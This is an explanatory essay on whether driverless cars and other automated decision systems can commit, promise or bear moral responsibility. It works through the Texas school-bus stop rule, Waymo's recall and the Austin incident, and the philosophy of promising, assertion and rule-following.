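# Whether automated decision systems can be held to moral and social commitments

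## What it means to commit and to be responsible

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes decisions with important effects on people, without a person deciding each case. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree over whether such a system can owe anyone anything, be responsible for what it does, or commit to an outcome. Driverless vehicles are a good example because they already make decisions on public roads with nobody in the driving seat. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports in its post *Advice, not control* (2026) that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drives over four million miles a week. The same questions arise for systems that decide on credit, benefits or medical treatment. Examples of their decisions in Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) include declining a credit card application and giving a donor organ to another patient.

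The example used throughout is the traffic rule that a driverless car must stay stopped for a school bus whose stop arm is out. The stop arm is a hinged sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Under the Texas version, which FindLaw reproduces, a driver coming from either direction must stop before reaching the bus and "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the other driver to go on, or the visual signal ends. A violation can cost a driver up to $1,250, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters School Bus Safety Efforts* (2016), which also counts 45 crashes in the previous year in which failure to stop for a school bus played a part. The rule is a useful example because its text specifies when the duty ends, and because the children it protects have usually made no agreement with the people who build and run the car. The example is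 also current, since federal regulators were still asking in November 2026 whether a recall had ended Waymo's violations, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

### How a driverless car decides

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within the conditions its designers set. It repeats a loop many times a second. Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, prediction estimates what each other road user will do next, and the planner sets the vehicle's next path and speed. For the bus rule, perception has to identify a school bus and detect the state of its lights and arm, prediction has to allow for a child running into the road, and the planner has to set the speed to zero and keep it there.

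Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system in more detail. A fast component combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects on a map. A slower one, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images. For example, a burning vehicle ahead may be a reason to turn round even if the lane is physically clear. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths, which separate onboard software then checks. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that rivals run a risk by relying on single end-to-end models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the designs more alike than that contrast implies, though it too singles out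 Waymo's fast sensor component.

In a design like this, engineers can write a traffic rule as a check that every path must pass, or the system can learn it as a tendency, since Waymo also trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties. Waymo's account does not list the rules that its checking layer enforces, so it does not show whether the bus rule is a check or a learned tendency.

When the system cannot identify what it detects, it can request help from remote assistants, who answer a driverless vehicle's questions without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They do not watch the cars continuously, and Waymo describes their answers as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". The advice can matter a great deal. According to a preliminary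 federal report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a stopped car in Austin sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" in January 2026. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The parties behind the car are a developer that designs and trains the system, an operator that runs the fleet and employs or hires the assistants, and sometimes a passenger. Waymo is both developer and operator. How people and the system divide the work depends on the level of automation, usually defined by SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving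 within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary, so anyone on board is only a passenger.

Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intended, so a Level 4 car that illegally passes a school bus's stop arm is still Level 4. SAE International also rejects the word "autonomous" for driving systems. It calls a system cooperative if it depends on outside parties for important functions, and it says even the most advanced systems are not "self-governing" because they run algorithms and obey their users' commands. This choice of vocabulary in an engineering standard doesn't settle the philosophical question.

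### Four senses of "commit"

People who say that a system is committed to an outcome may mean that it keeps pursuing the outcome. The technical name is a persistent intention, a goal that a system keeps pursuing until a stated condition for dropping it holds. The Texas rule already has this shape, with standing still as the goal and the three events in the statute as the conditions for dropping it. But a car can stand still in front of a bus without any such goal. Its planner may choose zero speed because a child is crossing and choose ten miles an hour a moment later because the child has gone, with the arm still out. From the outside, that would look like the fault that Waymo identified in 2025, when, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), cars might slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. Persistence also depends on what the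 system registers. A false report that the signals are off ends the wait just as a true one does, so the Austin car may have had a perfectly persistent goal and dropped it on bad information. (Logicians have given the idea several exact definitions, which differ over when a goal may lapse.)

A system might also count as committed because it has no alternative left. Precommitment means removing or penalising one's own later options in order to keep to a course of action. For example, an interlock could cut power to a car's wheels for as long as its cameras detect a school bus's extended stop arm, however highly the planner rated moving off. A software layer that checks planned paths and rejects any that pass the bus would have the same effect. Penalties during training shape what the planner prefers, but they no longer apply once the car is on the road, so they produce at most a steady tendency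 to stop.

Calling the car precommitted is somewhat loose, because engineers fit the interlock and, on a strict reading, the company has bound itself through its car. The interlock also removes an option that somebody may need, for example when a stop arm has jammed and an ambulance is waiting behind the car. Designers will therefore want a way to release it. If a remote assistant's answer can do so, the car's commitment is only as reliable as those answers.

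Engineers often mean something stricter, a guarantee, which is a proof that a system will behave in a certain way as long as stated assumptions hold. The stopping half of the bus rule shows what one looks like. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the delay between registering the arm and braking, and *b* the deceleration that the brakes deliver. The car then needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

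in which to stop. At 35 miles an hour (15.6 metres a second), with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, figures chosen only for illustration, *d* comes to about 38 metres. It follows that a car which registers every extended arm from at least 38 metres away, and drives no faster than that, will stop short of the bus. For the staying half, an engineer would have to show that the program never issues a command to move while the arm registers as extended. All of this is compatible with a car that hits the bus on ice, or drives past an arm that a lorry hid from its cameras, because in those cases an assumption has failed and the proof has not.

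Waymo says it aims for safety that is "proven, not just promised", and offers as evidence simulation, automated review of driving logs and more than 100 million driverless miles. These can be very good evidence of how often something goes wrong, but they are not a guarantee in the sense just given.

Finally, the system may owe the outcome to somebody. A social commitment is an obligation that one party (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor), who may demand it or release the debtor from it. The obvious creditors under the bus rule are the children, with parents, the school district and the state acting for them. Of the three events that end the duty, only the bus driver's signal resembles a release by a creditor's agent. The debtor is harder to identify. Under the current Texas code, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Texas § 545.454* (2026), an engaged driving system is the vehicle's operator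 for judging compliance with traffic law, so the breach is the system's. But under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), the citation goes to the holder of the vehicle's authorization.

Owing someone an action is independent of being able to do it or doing it reliably. The gate at a railway crossing reliably keeps cars off the line but owes nobody anything, while a company can owe it to parents that its cars will stop, even if the cars can't yet do so. A jammed interlock or a false assumption leaves something to repair, but when a party fails to do what it owed, someone has also been wronged and can complain.

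### Acts and results

Stopping is an act, whereas children's safety is a result that the car only partly controls. A car that waits correctly cannot stop the driver in the next lane from passing. In Austin, the NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus.

A self-driving car can persist in protecting children, by slowing early and leaving room, and still fail through no defect of its own. It cannot precommit to their safety, because that would mean ruling out every action that could endanger them, and many of those actions are other people's. A guarantee would need assumptions about those people, for instance that no child runs out from closer than the stopping distance, and would depend mostly on those assumptions. Owing is more flexible, because a party can owe something for events it doesn't control. An insurer owes payment after a storm it could not prevent, and a company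 could likewise promise to compensate any child its cars injure, whatever the cause.

Commitments to results therefore tend to appear in a weakened form. Waymo says that it releases a new version of its driver only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk", which is a claim about the level of risk and not a guarantee that any particular child will be safe. The difference between an act and a result is one of degree, since even stopping depends on brakes and tyres, but it still matters when judging cases. A child's injury does not by itself show that the car broke its commitment to stop, and the Austin car failed to remain stopped although nobody was hurt.

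### Kinds of responsibility

Waymo's help pages state that in autonomous mode "the car is responsible for its own driving at all times". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Koopman (2026) objects that a car which has contacted a person for help is hardly in autonomous mode. He has a point, but the word "responsible" is also ambiguous, with at least six possible meanings. Suppose the events in Austin had happened as they did, except that the car struck a child when it moved off.

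Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a careful scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but nobody would condemn her for them. The car is responsible for the child's injury in this sense, and so are the assistant who answered "No" and the engineers whose software acted on the answer.

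Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The scientist ought to check her tubes for cracks whether or not anything ever leaks, and the assistant ought to look properly before answering. SAE International also assigns a role to the driving system, but it means the part that the designers expect the system to play. Lauwaert and Oimann mean a duty, and whoever neglects it becomes a candidate for blame. Having a role in SAE's sense does not imply having such a duty.

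Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it may exist without moral fault. A court could order the company to compensate the family even if every engineer had been careful.

That leaves moral responsibility, which Lauwaert and Oimann treat as one thing, being the right target for praise or blame. The philosopher Gary Watson, in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), had already divided it into attributability and accountability. David Shoemaker, in "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011), argued that a full theory needs all three notions in his title, and that T. M. Scanlon's influential account had conflated the first two.

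An act is attributable to someone when it expresses what that person values or cares about. An assistant who guesses because the queue is long shows carelessness, but she shows nothing about herself if her screen freezes. The car's planner is harder to judge. It may in effect weigh delay against risk, which looks a little like having values, but people chose the weights or the training that produced them. So if the car drives impatiently, we may learn more about the company than about the car.

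An agent is answerable if others can legitimately demand that it explain and justify what it did. A log could supply much of the explanation, including the sensor readings, the question, the reply and the path the planner selected. Justification also requires somebody to defend the decision or concede that it was wrong. Müller wrote in 2020 that expecting an AI system to explain its reasoning would require "far more serious moral autonomy than we currently attribute to AI systems". Language models now produce fluent explanations on request, but fluency does not show whether the system can stand behind them.

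Being accountable means being subject to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends. The company can pay and apologise, and a regulator can take away the company's permit. Taking the car off the road would protect other children, but it is far from clear that this would punish anything.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions on blame, and both go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can each make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that it was up to the person whether the thing happened. Many philosophers now take this to mean that the person was reasons-responsive, or able to recognise reasons for acting and to change her behaviour when those reasons changed. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or at least ought to have known, what she was doing and that it was wrong.

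The car has control in the same sense as a thermostat, but much more of it, since it senses its surroundings and adjusts the brakes. SAE International warns against using the word "control" without qualification, because its legal senses may have little to do with engineering control loops. The same caution applies to its moral sense. A car that brakes for a stop arm and moves off when the arm folds has changed its behaviour as the reasons changed. But people disagree about whether it recognised them as reasons, and so about whether it could be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and properly be blamed or praised for what it does.

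The people involved meet the conditions of control and knowledge to different degrees. A passenger in a Level 4 car normally meets neither, because she has no driving to do. The assistant controlled her answer but not what the system did with it, and her knowledge depended on what her screen displayed. If the arm was plainly visible, failing to notice it does not excuse her. The developer had a great deal of control, but exercised it months earlier and over the design as a whole. With machine learning, as Müller points out, programmers may not know which patterns the system relies on. The developer could not have known about this street on this morning, but it could know that some of its cars would sooner or later pass a bus illegally. Waymo had already recalled its software over such violations by the time of the January incident in Austin, so it could not have claimed to be unaware of the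 general risk.

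## Arguments on whether a machine can owe anyone a promise

The duty to stop for a school bus comes from a statute, and it binds whoever counts as the car's operator, whether or not they agreed to it. Someone who makes a promise creates a duty themselves, usually by saying something, and owes it to the person they are speaking to. If a machine could promise, it could take on a duty by its own act, without a legislature having to impose one. Most philosophers who have written on the question think that no existing machine can do this. They disagree about why, and about who owes what when a machine produces words that would count as a promise from a person.

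Suppose a driverless car stops at a crossing without traffic lights, and a panel on its front displays "safe to cross". A pedestrian reads this and steps into the road, but when she is halfway across, the car moves off. She jumps back unhurt. She clearly has a complaint, but it is less clear who it is against, and whether somebody broke a promise to her or only ran a faulty machine near her.

### Conditions for a promise

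The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known list of conditions for promising in *Speech Acts* (1969), a book about acts that people perform by saying something, such as promising, ordering or stating. On his account, the speaker must talk about a future act of his own that the hearer would prefer him to do and that he would not obviously do anyway. He must be able to do it, or at least think he can. He must also intend to do it, and intend his words to place him under an obligation to do it. Searle called undertaking this obligation the essential condition. He relaxed the requirement that the speaker intend to do the act, because a liar who promises without that intention has still promised. The speaker need only take responsibility for having the intention.

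The car meets several of these conditions. It can stay where it is, the pedestrian would prefer it to, and enough drivers fail to wait that it isn't obvious the car will. If its planner has a persistent goal of staying stopped until the crossing is clear, the car also has something that works like an intention. But if Searle is right about the liar, a promisor is bound by the obligation he undertakes, not by his plans, so the car could have this goal without having promised anything.

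On its face, "safe to cross" is a statement about the road, and much of the literature on machine speech concerns assertion, the act of stating something as true. Ball argues in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* that to commit to something, whether by promising or asserting, is to incur an obligation to ensure it. Someone who promises to come to dinner meets that obligation by turning up, and someone who asserts that there is a goldfinch in the yard meets it by knowing that there is. The words on the panel seem to carry both obligations, since the safety of the crossing depends partly on what the car does next. Whoever is speaking ought to know that no other vehicle is coming and ought to keep the car still.

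Ball notes that a speaker can retract an assertion, which ends the commitment from that moment on. A promisor cannot withdraw a promise, because only the promisee can release him. Suppose the panel had changed to "do not cross" while the pedestrian was halfway over, and the car had then moved. The company could reply that it withdrew the message before the car moved if the message was only an assertion, but not if it was a promise, since she had not released anybody. She needs a promise because an assertion could be withdrawn while she is still in the road.

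### What the pedestrian gains

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the expectations they create. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something. He knows she wants to be sure of it, he aims to make her sure, and they both understand this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification. She gains an expectation that morality supports. His obligation comes from a general moral principle that applies to anyone who gives such an assurance.

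Margaret Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands* (2018), and the German philosopher Adolf Reinach, in a work of 1913, hold that a promisee gains a more personal right to demand the promised act. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin 2025) compares their theories. If Laura promises to call Sam, only Sam has the standing to demand the call and to rebuke her if she doesn't make it. Gilbert argues that a general moral principle cannot explain this, because everyone has the same standing to demand compliance with a moral requirement, if anyone does. Scanlon can answer that his principle does single out the promisee, since only the promisee can release the promisor. Gilbert would reply that this power to waive the duty falls short of a right to demand its performance.

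Gilbert and Reinach disagree about how the right comes into being. For Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment. The two parties commit themselves to endorse, as a body, a plan for one of them to do something, and they do so through both parties' open expressions, which are common knowledge between them. Reinach thought that promises produce claims and obligations by their nature and that there is no deeper explanation. Salice and Massin side with Reinach, arguing against Gilbert that a promise doesn't always need the other party's acceptance. On both theories, a weightier duty can override a promise without cancelling it. If the car had moved to let an ambulance through, the promise would still have existed, and somebody would still owe the pedestrian an explanation.

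On Scanlon's account, the pedestrian lost an assurance she had relied on for her safety, and the wrongdoer is whoever deliberately gave it to her. That description fits the company much better than the car. The panel's only purpose is to make pedestrians expect the car to wait, and the people who installed it knew that pedestrians want to be sure. Gilbert's account requires two parties who can commit themselves. The pedestrian arguably did her part by stepping out, but the car could do its part only if it was capable of commitment. For Reinach, the pedestrian would have a claim once she had read the words, provided that somebody had made the promise. So a theory of what promisees gain does not settle whether the car can make a promise.

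### The case against the car as promisor

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those who deal with it can sanction it. In their view, language models that have only learned to predict text lack the descriptive function. Further training for correctness may provide it, but nobody can sanction the models even then. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctioning in Butlin and Viebahn's sense requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this tracking, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility does not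 harm it, and it seems wrong to say that anyone can sanction it.

The car with the panel closely resembles that thermometer. Pedestrians can learn how far to trust the panel, and engineers can use complaints to retrain the software, but only the company suffers when people stop trusting the panel. On this view, the car has asserted nothing. Butlin and Viebahn wrote about assertion, but their point seems to apply even more strongly to promises, because a right to demand performance is of little use against a party to whom nothing matters. One weakness of requiring that lost credibility be bad for the speaker is that this also excludes some humans. Williams and Bayne observe that losing credibility is not bad for toddlers in any robust sense, yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be telling us something.

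Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, judging that something is so is an act for which others may hold you responsible. A person who claims that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and must defend the claim if challenged. Some of these commitments are practical. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of grabbing a toy and running, doesn't really mean what he says. If asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible, and machines can't be responsible for their acts, then machines can't assert.

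Sparrow and Flenady call the result a testimony gap. We rely on testimony when we believe something because somebody has told us. Brandom compares it with a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" in front of red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we can from a photocell, but the parrot has not given us its word. If the panel is like the parrot, the pedestrian had at best a reading from an instrument. A person can vouch for the machine, but its output then becomes a claim that the person may have to defend. Replying "the machine said so" would at most excuse the person, and would not justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady say that vouching plasters over the gap without closing it, since a community may always discover later that relying on the machine was irresponsible. The company seems to have vouched for the panel by putting it on the road, so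 the company's claim to the pedestrian was false.

Sparrow and Flenady's traffic-light example works better against chatbots than against driverless cars. They concede that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing isn't green, but they say that it can't stop when a light turns red and that nobody can hold it responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights. If a car's panel and brakes use the same estimate of the scene, its words are also connected to its actions in a way that the two-year-old's are not. That leaves the claim that nobody can hold the car responsible, which is the premise Sparrow and Flenady started from. Their own reason for it is that we can't make sense of remorse or punishment in something without an expressive face and body, though they say readers may supply a different reason. Their argument therefore shows what follows if machines are not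 moral agents, but it can't be used to prove that they aren't.

Keshet (2026) argues for that premise about language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He claims that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the ability to take on a commitment and recognise it as one's own. This requires intrinsic intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something for the thinker and not only for an observer, and a capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as something she is committed to, and she can tell later whether she kept to it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet holds that the model lacks both capacities and that random selection doesn't supply them.

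Keshet is surely right that randomness is not choice, since a car that rolled dice before moving off would be no more an agent than one that didn't. But this shows only that randomness doesn't provide agency. His claim that nothing else in the system provides it depends on older arguments by Searle and others that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and many philosophers reject those arguments. His description of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, but developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning on answers the models have sampled. He also limits his conclusion to systems that learn by predicting the next token and generate their output by sampling. That may cover a language model on board a car but not necessarily the planner that moved it. If his argument does extend to the whole car, then the car was not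 unfaithful to anyone at the crossing, and its incorrect words were a malfunction, like a thermometer's wrong reading.

Some of these arguments depend on facts about particular systems. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), for example, maintains that language models can't learn causal relations, so can't understand other minds, and so can't perform speech acts. A better model could in principle make the first claim false. Fenoglio's argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) doesn't depend on how capable a system is. He says that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw their trust, and where you bear the consequences. No test of a machine's behaviour could show that it occupies such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. Texas law takes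 a small step in this direction by treating an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator, but the citation still goes to the company, so the system bears no consequences.

### Proxies, fictions and partial speech

If the car did not promise anything, perhaps the company made a promise through it. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, suggested treating machine speech as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes someone else responsible. In his model, as Williams and Bayne retell it, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is answerable for what she says. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), similarly attribute the speech acts of systems that generate language to the people and organisations behind them, such as a police department that uses one to issue traffic fines.

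Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal, since no human decided on or endorsed what it says in a given conversation. This objection has little force against the panel, because people at the company chose its three words and installed it so that pedestrians would act on them. Butlin and Viebahn raise a harder objection. They distinguish proxies that merely pass on a message, like a person reading from another's script, from proxies that have discretion to speak for the principal. Proxies with discretion make their own assertions about what the principal thinks, which brings back the doubts about whether a machine can assert. The car doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its words come from a script, but its software controls when they appear, and nobody at the company had any view about this pedestrian or this street.

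The company does not need one, however, because it can make a standing promise that whenever one of its cars shows these words, the car will wait for the person in front of it. A railway company does much the same when a machine sells a ticket while all its staff are asleep. The company decided in advance what it would be bound to do, and the sale determines when and to whom it becomes bound. If we understand the panel this way, then on the proxy account the company promised the pedestrian that the car would wait and broke that promise when the car moved, whether or not the car understood anything.

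Another option is to treat a machine's promise as fiction. Fintan Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), argues that people who converse with a chatbot are engaged in make-believe and treat it as a character who can speak, much as a cardboard box can serve as a fire engine. On this view, the car at the crossing promised to wait and broke its word within the story, but in reality it made no promise. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with calculators. A more practical difficulty in the car's case is that the pedestrian was not pretending. She really did rely on the car's words in front of a moving vehicle, as the company intended. Even if the promise was fictional, a company that invites people to rely on a fiction in traffic has wronged them in some other way.

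Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make proto-assertions. Children learning to speak have, for a time, only some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them only in part. Chatbots may be similar, though with a different mix of abilities. They often defend, explain and retract what they have said. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside some models that track whether a statement is true. Altering those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, which suggests that the patterns function somewhat like beliefs. Green and Michel had denied that such a halfway state is possible, arguing that promising and asserting do not come in degrees.

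By this standard the panel is a weaker case than a chatbot, because it can't explain or defend its three words if the pedestrian questions them. A car that talked to her through a language model would be a stronger case. But proto-assertion is easier to accept than proto-promising. Understanding comes in degrees, and perhaps belief does too, whereas the pedestrian needs to know whether anyone was obliged to keep the car still. Learning that the car was partly able to take on an obligation would not help her decide whom to complain to. Parents do hold small children to promises the children don't yet fully understand, but they do so largely to teach them, and an adult usually takes responsibility if something serious goes wrong.

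### Can a company owe what its machine has promised?

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that the company often can't stand in for the machine. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed such gaps in cases of car crashes and weapons, where, on Löhr's account, the missing responsibility is impersonal. A drunk driver, for example, answers to the whole community as well as to his victim. The duties that come with speech are directed, because a speaker owes it to the person he addresses to tell the truth and keep his promises. Löhr thinks this creates a separate kind of gap when the speaker is a machine.

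Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But he then imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home and, according to its manual, will make mistakes for about a year. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Later it "promises" to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and fails to. Amazon's technicians can't find out why it failed, and they find no fault in the device, because making mistakes is part of how it learns. Löhr concludes that the owner can't reasonably blame Amazon for the broken promise, and that Alexa is the only remaining candidate. He argues that we must therefore either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or admit that we have no words for what they do. He finds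 the first option more attractive.

It is doubtful that the problem arises because promises are owed to particular people. Companies owe things to particular people all the time. Amazon, for example, owes the chocolate to the customer who ordered it, not to the public at large. The oven is different because Amazon can't predict or control a device that is still learning. This is the usual argument for responsibility gaps, and if it fails for crashes, it will probably fail here too.

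Lack of control is also a weaker excuse for breaking a promise than for causing an accident. Someone who promises that a parcel will arrive on Friday has broken the promise if the courier loses it, even if he chose the courier carefully. He may not deserve much blame, but he still owes the recipient an apology and perhaps a replacement. Similarly, Amazon could owe the product that Alexa said it would buy even if nobody at Amazon could have prevented the failure. Löhr's example suggests otherwise mainly because the owner's manual included a warning to expect mistakes. We could equally say that Amazon declined to promise, in which case there is no broken promise to answer for. Löhr himself says that Amazon becomes liable if the errors continue after the learning period.

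These differences favour the pedestrian at the crossing. She bought nothing and read no manual, so the company can't tell her that the car is still learning her habits. The company addressed her directly through the panel, so she has her own complaint in addition to the public's complaint about dangerous driving. It would have owed her the same care as everyone else on the road even if the panel had been blank, but displaying the words added a promise to her in particular. A tribunal can hold a company to words that its software produced, as a Canadian one did with an airline's chatbot.

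Löhr is more persuasive about long relationships. A person who has confided in a chatbot for a year and finds that it has broken a promise may want something from the chatbot that a letter from its maker can't provide. But it is hard to see how making the chatbot responsible would provide it. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, which look sincere but can't achieve what apologies between people do. If that is right, a person with a claim against a chatbot could demand that it make amends but would receive only a rote apology.

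Löhr's choice between broader responsibility and having no words is also too narrow. One alternative is proto-assertion. Another is to treat the machine like Brandom's parrot, as a "reliable instrument", which is a good description of many machines that produce sentences. Löhr allows in a footnote that we might make sense of speech acts without obligations. If so, we could say that Alexa promised to buy the product without implying an obligation, and we wouldn't have to find somebody who owes it.

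### Expectation without obligation

In *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014), the philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice discuss how to build robots that engage in commitments, are motivated to honour them and expect the same of others. On a pragmatic view of this kind, we should judge a robot's commitment by whether it does what commitments do between people, which is largely to create expectations and keep them stable enough to plan around. The sociologist Elena Esposito, whose work Fenoglio builds on, similarly holds that algorithms can stabilise expectations without understanding anything.

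This view suits traffic well. A pedestrian facing a car cares mostly about whether it will stay put, and if cars that show "safe to cross" always wait, people will come to rely on the message whether or not philosophers decide that machines can make promises. On this view, when the car moved off, its commitment failed in practice. It let the pedestrian down and made the message less useful to everyone who hears about the incident. Engineers can measure and reduce that sort of failure, but they can't do the same for a lack of intrinsic intentionality.

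But a person can rely on something without being owed it. A commuter whose bus always leaves three minutes late may time her walk to the stop accordingly. If the bus leaves on time one morning and she misses it, she has no grounds for complaint, because nobody undertook to be late. An obligation can also exist without reliance. Suppose that the pedestrian distrusts the panel and stays on the kerb, and the car moves off while the words are still showing. If Reinach is right, somebody has broken a promise to her, even though it did her no harm. The pragmatic view cannot account for this broken promise, and Scanlon's theory has trouble with it too.

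The car company deliberately encouraged pedestrians to count on the panel, whereas the bus company never tried to make anyone count on the delay. Under Scanlon's principle, someone who deliberately creates an expectation to reassure others is bound by it. The car can therefore provide the reliability, while the company has the intention and owes the duty.

The company could try to promise less by having the panel read "stopped", which would report only what the car was doing and leave the pedestrian to judge the rest. That might avoid a promise, but the company would still have to consider how people read the panel. Scanlon's separate principle for such cases requires people to take due care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to believe that those others would suffer a significant loss as a result. If the company knows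 that pedestrians treat "stopped" as an invitation to cross, it has to design the car with that in mind or find a clearer word.

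## Arguments on following rules and acting for moral reasons

A driverless car that waits behind a school bus may be doing any of three things. Its behaviour may merely match the school bus rule, without the system using that rule. The system may contain the rule and use it to choose a path. Or the car may wait because a child could step into the road, which is the reason the rule exists. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in each case. The company can keep its own promises with a car that merely matches the rule, so the difference matters mainly to whether anyone could hold the car itself to a moral commitment.

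Immanuel Kant drew the classic contrast between following a rule and acting for moral reasons in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even an inexperienced child, because honesty is good for business. Kant argues that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. A self-driving car's planner that waits because waiting earned high scores in training is similar, since it would have driven on if the scores had been different. However, the shopkeeper could have been honest for honesty's sake, while it is unclear whether the planner has any motive.

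Kant also wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, while only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. Software that looks up a stored rule seems to fall in between. Unlike a falling stone, it uses a representation of the rule, but it does not understand why the rule should bind it. For Kant, a driver who waits out of fondness for children acts from inclination, not duty. Most philosophers who write about machines set a lower standard and would count concern for the children as a moral reason.

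### Why past behaviour fits many rules

It is hard to tell which rule a system follows, because any stretch of behaviour fits more than one. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that, on some interpretation or other, any course of action can accord with a rule. Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to systems that learn from examples. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

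*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The right answer would then have been 5. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, so her record does not show which she meant. The sceptic challenges us to name any fact that does.

A planner can have the same problem. Suppose no school bus in its training data stopped for longer than four minutes. The recorded drives then fit both "wait until the arm folds" and "wait until the arm folds or four minutes have passed". If a child in a wheelchair needs six minutes to board, only the second rule lets the car go before the arm folds. Engineers can't tell from ten thousand correct but short stops which rule the car's behavior will fit in the fifth minute.

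Kripke asks what makes one continuation correct, which Barman and colleagues distinguish from the more familiar doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. Engineers would probably try to answer by running a long stop in simulation, but that only shows what the car will do. If the car moves off after four minutes, it has broken the Texas rule and followed the four-minute rule perfectly. Its dispositions include the early departure, so they cannot show that the departure was a mistake.

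Kripke answered that a continuation is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that a human speaker is corrected continuously, whereas a benchmark records past judgements about fixed cases. A driverless fleet is closer to the speaker's position, because regulators and school districts object when a car passes a bus. But engineers receive the objection and rewrite the software, while a learner driver whose instructor tells her off can change her own driving and argue back. The practice of correction explains why leaving after four minutes counts as a mistake, but it doesn't show that the car was trying to follow the rule it broke.

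Barman and colleagues also report an experiment on addition. The models they tested were nearly perfect on numbers up to the maximum length in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often raised the length at which this happened but did not prevent it. A person who understands addition makes more mistakes in longer sums but doesn't suddenly lose the ability, so the models had probably learned something narrower than addition. Success on longer sums would have proved less than this failure did, because any test is finite and a more elaborate version of quus would fit its results.

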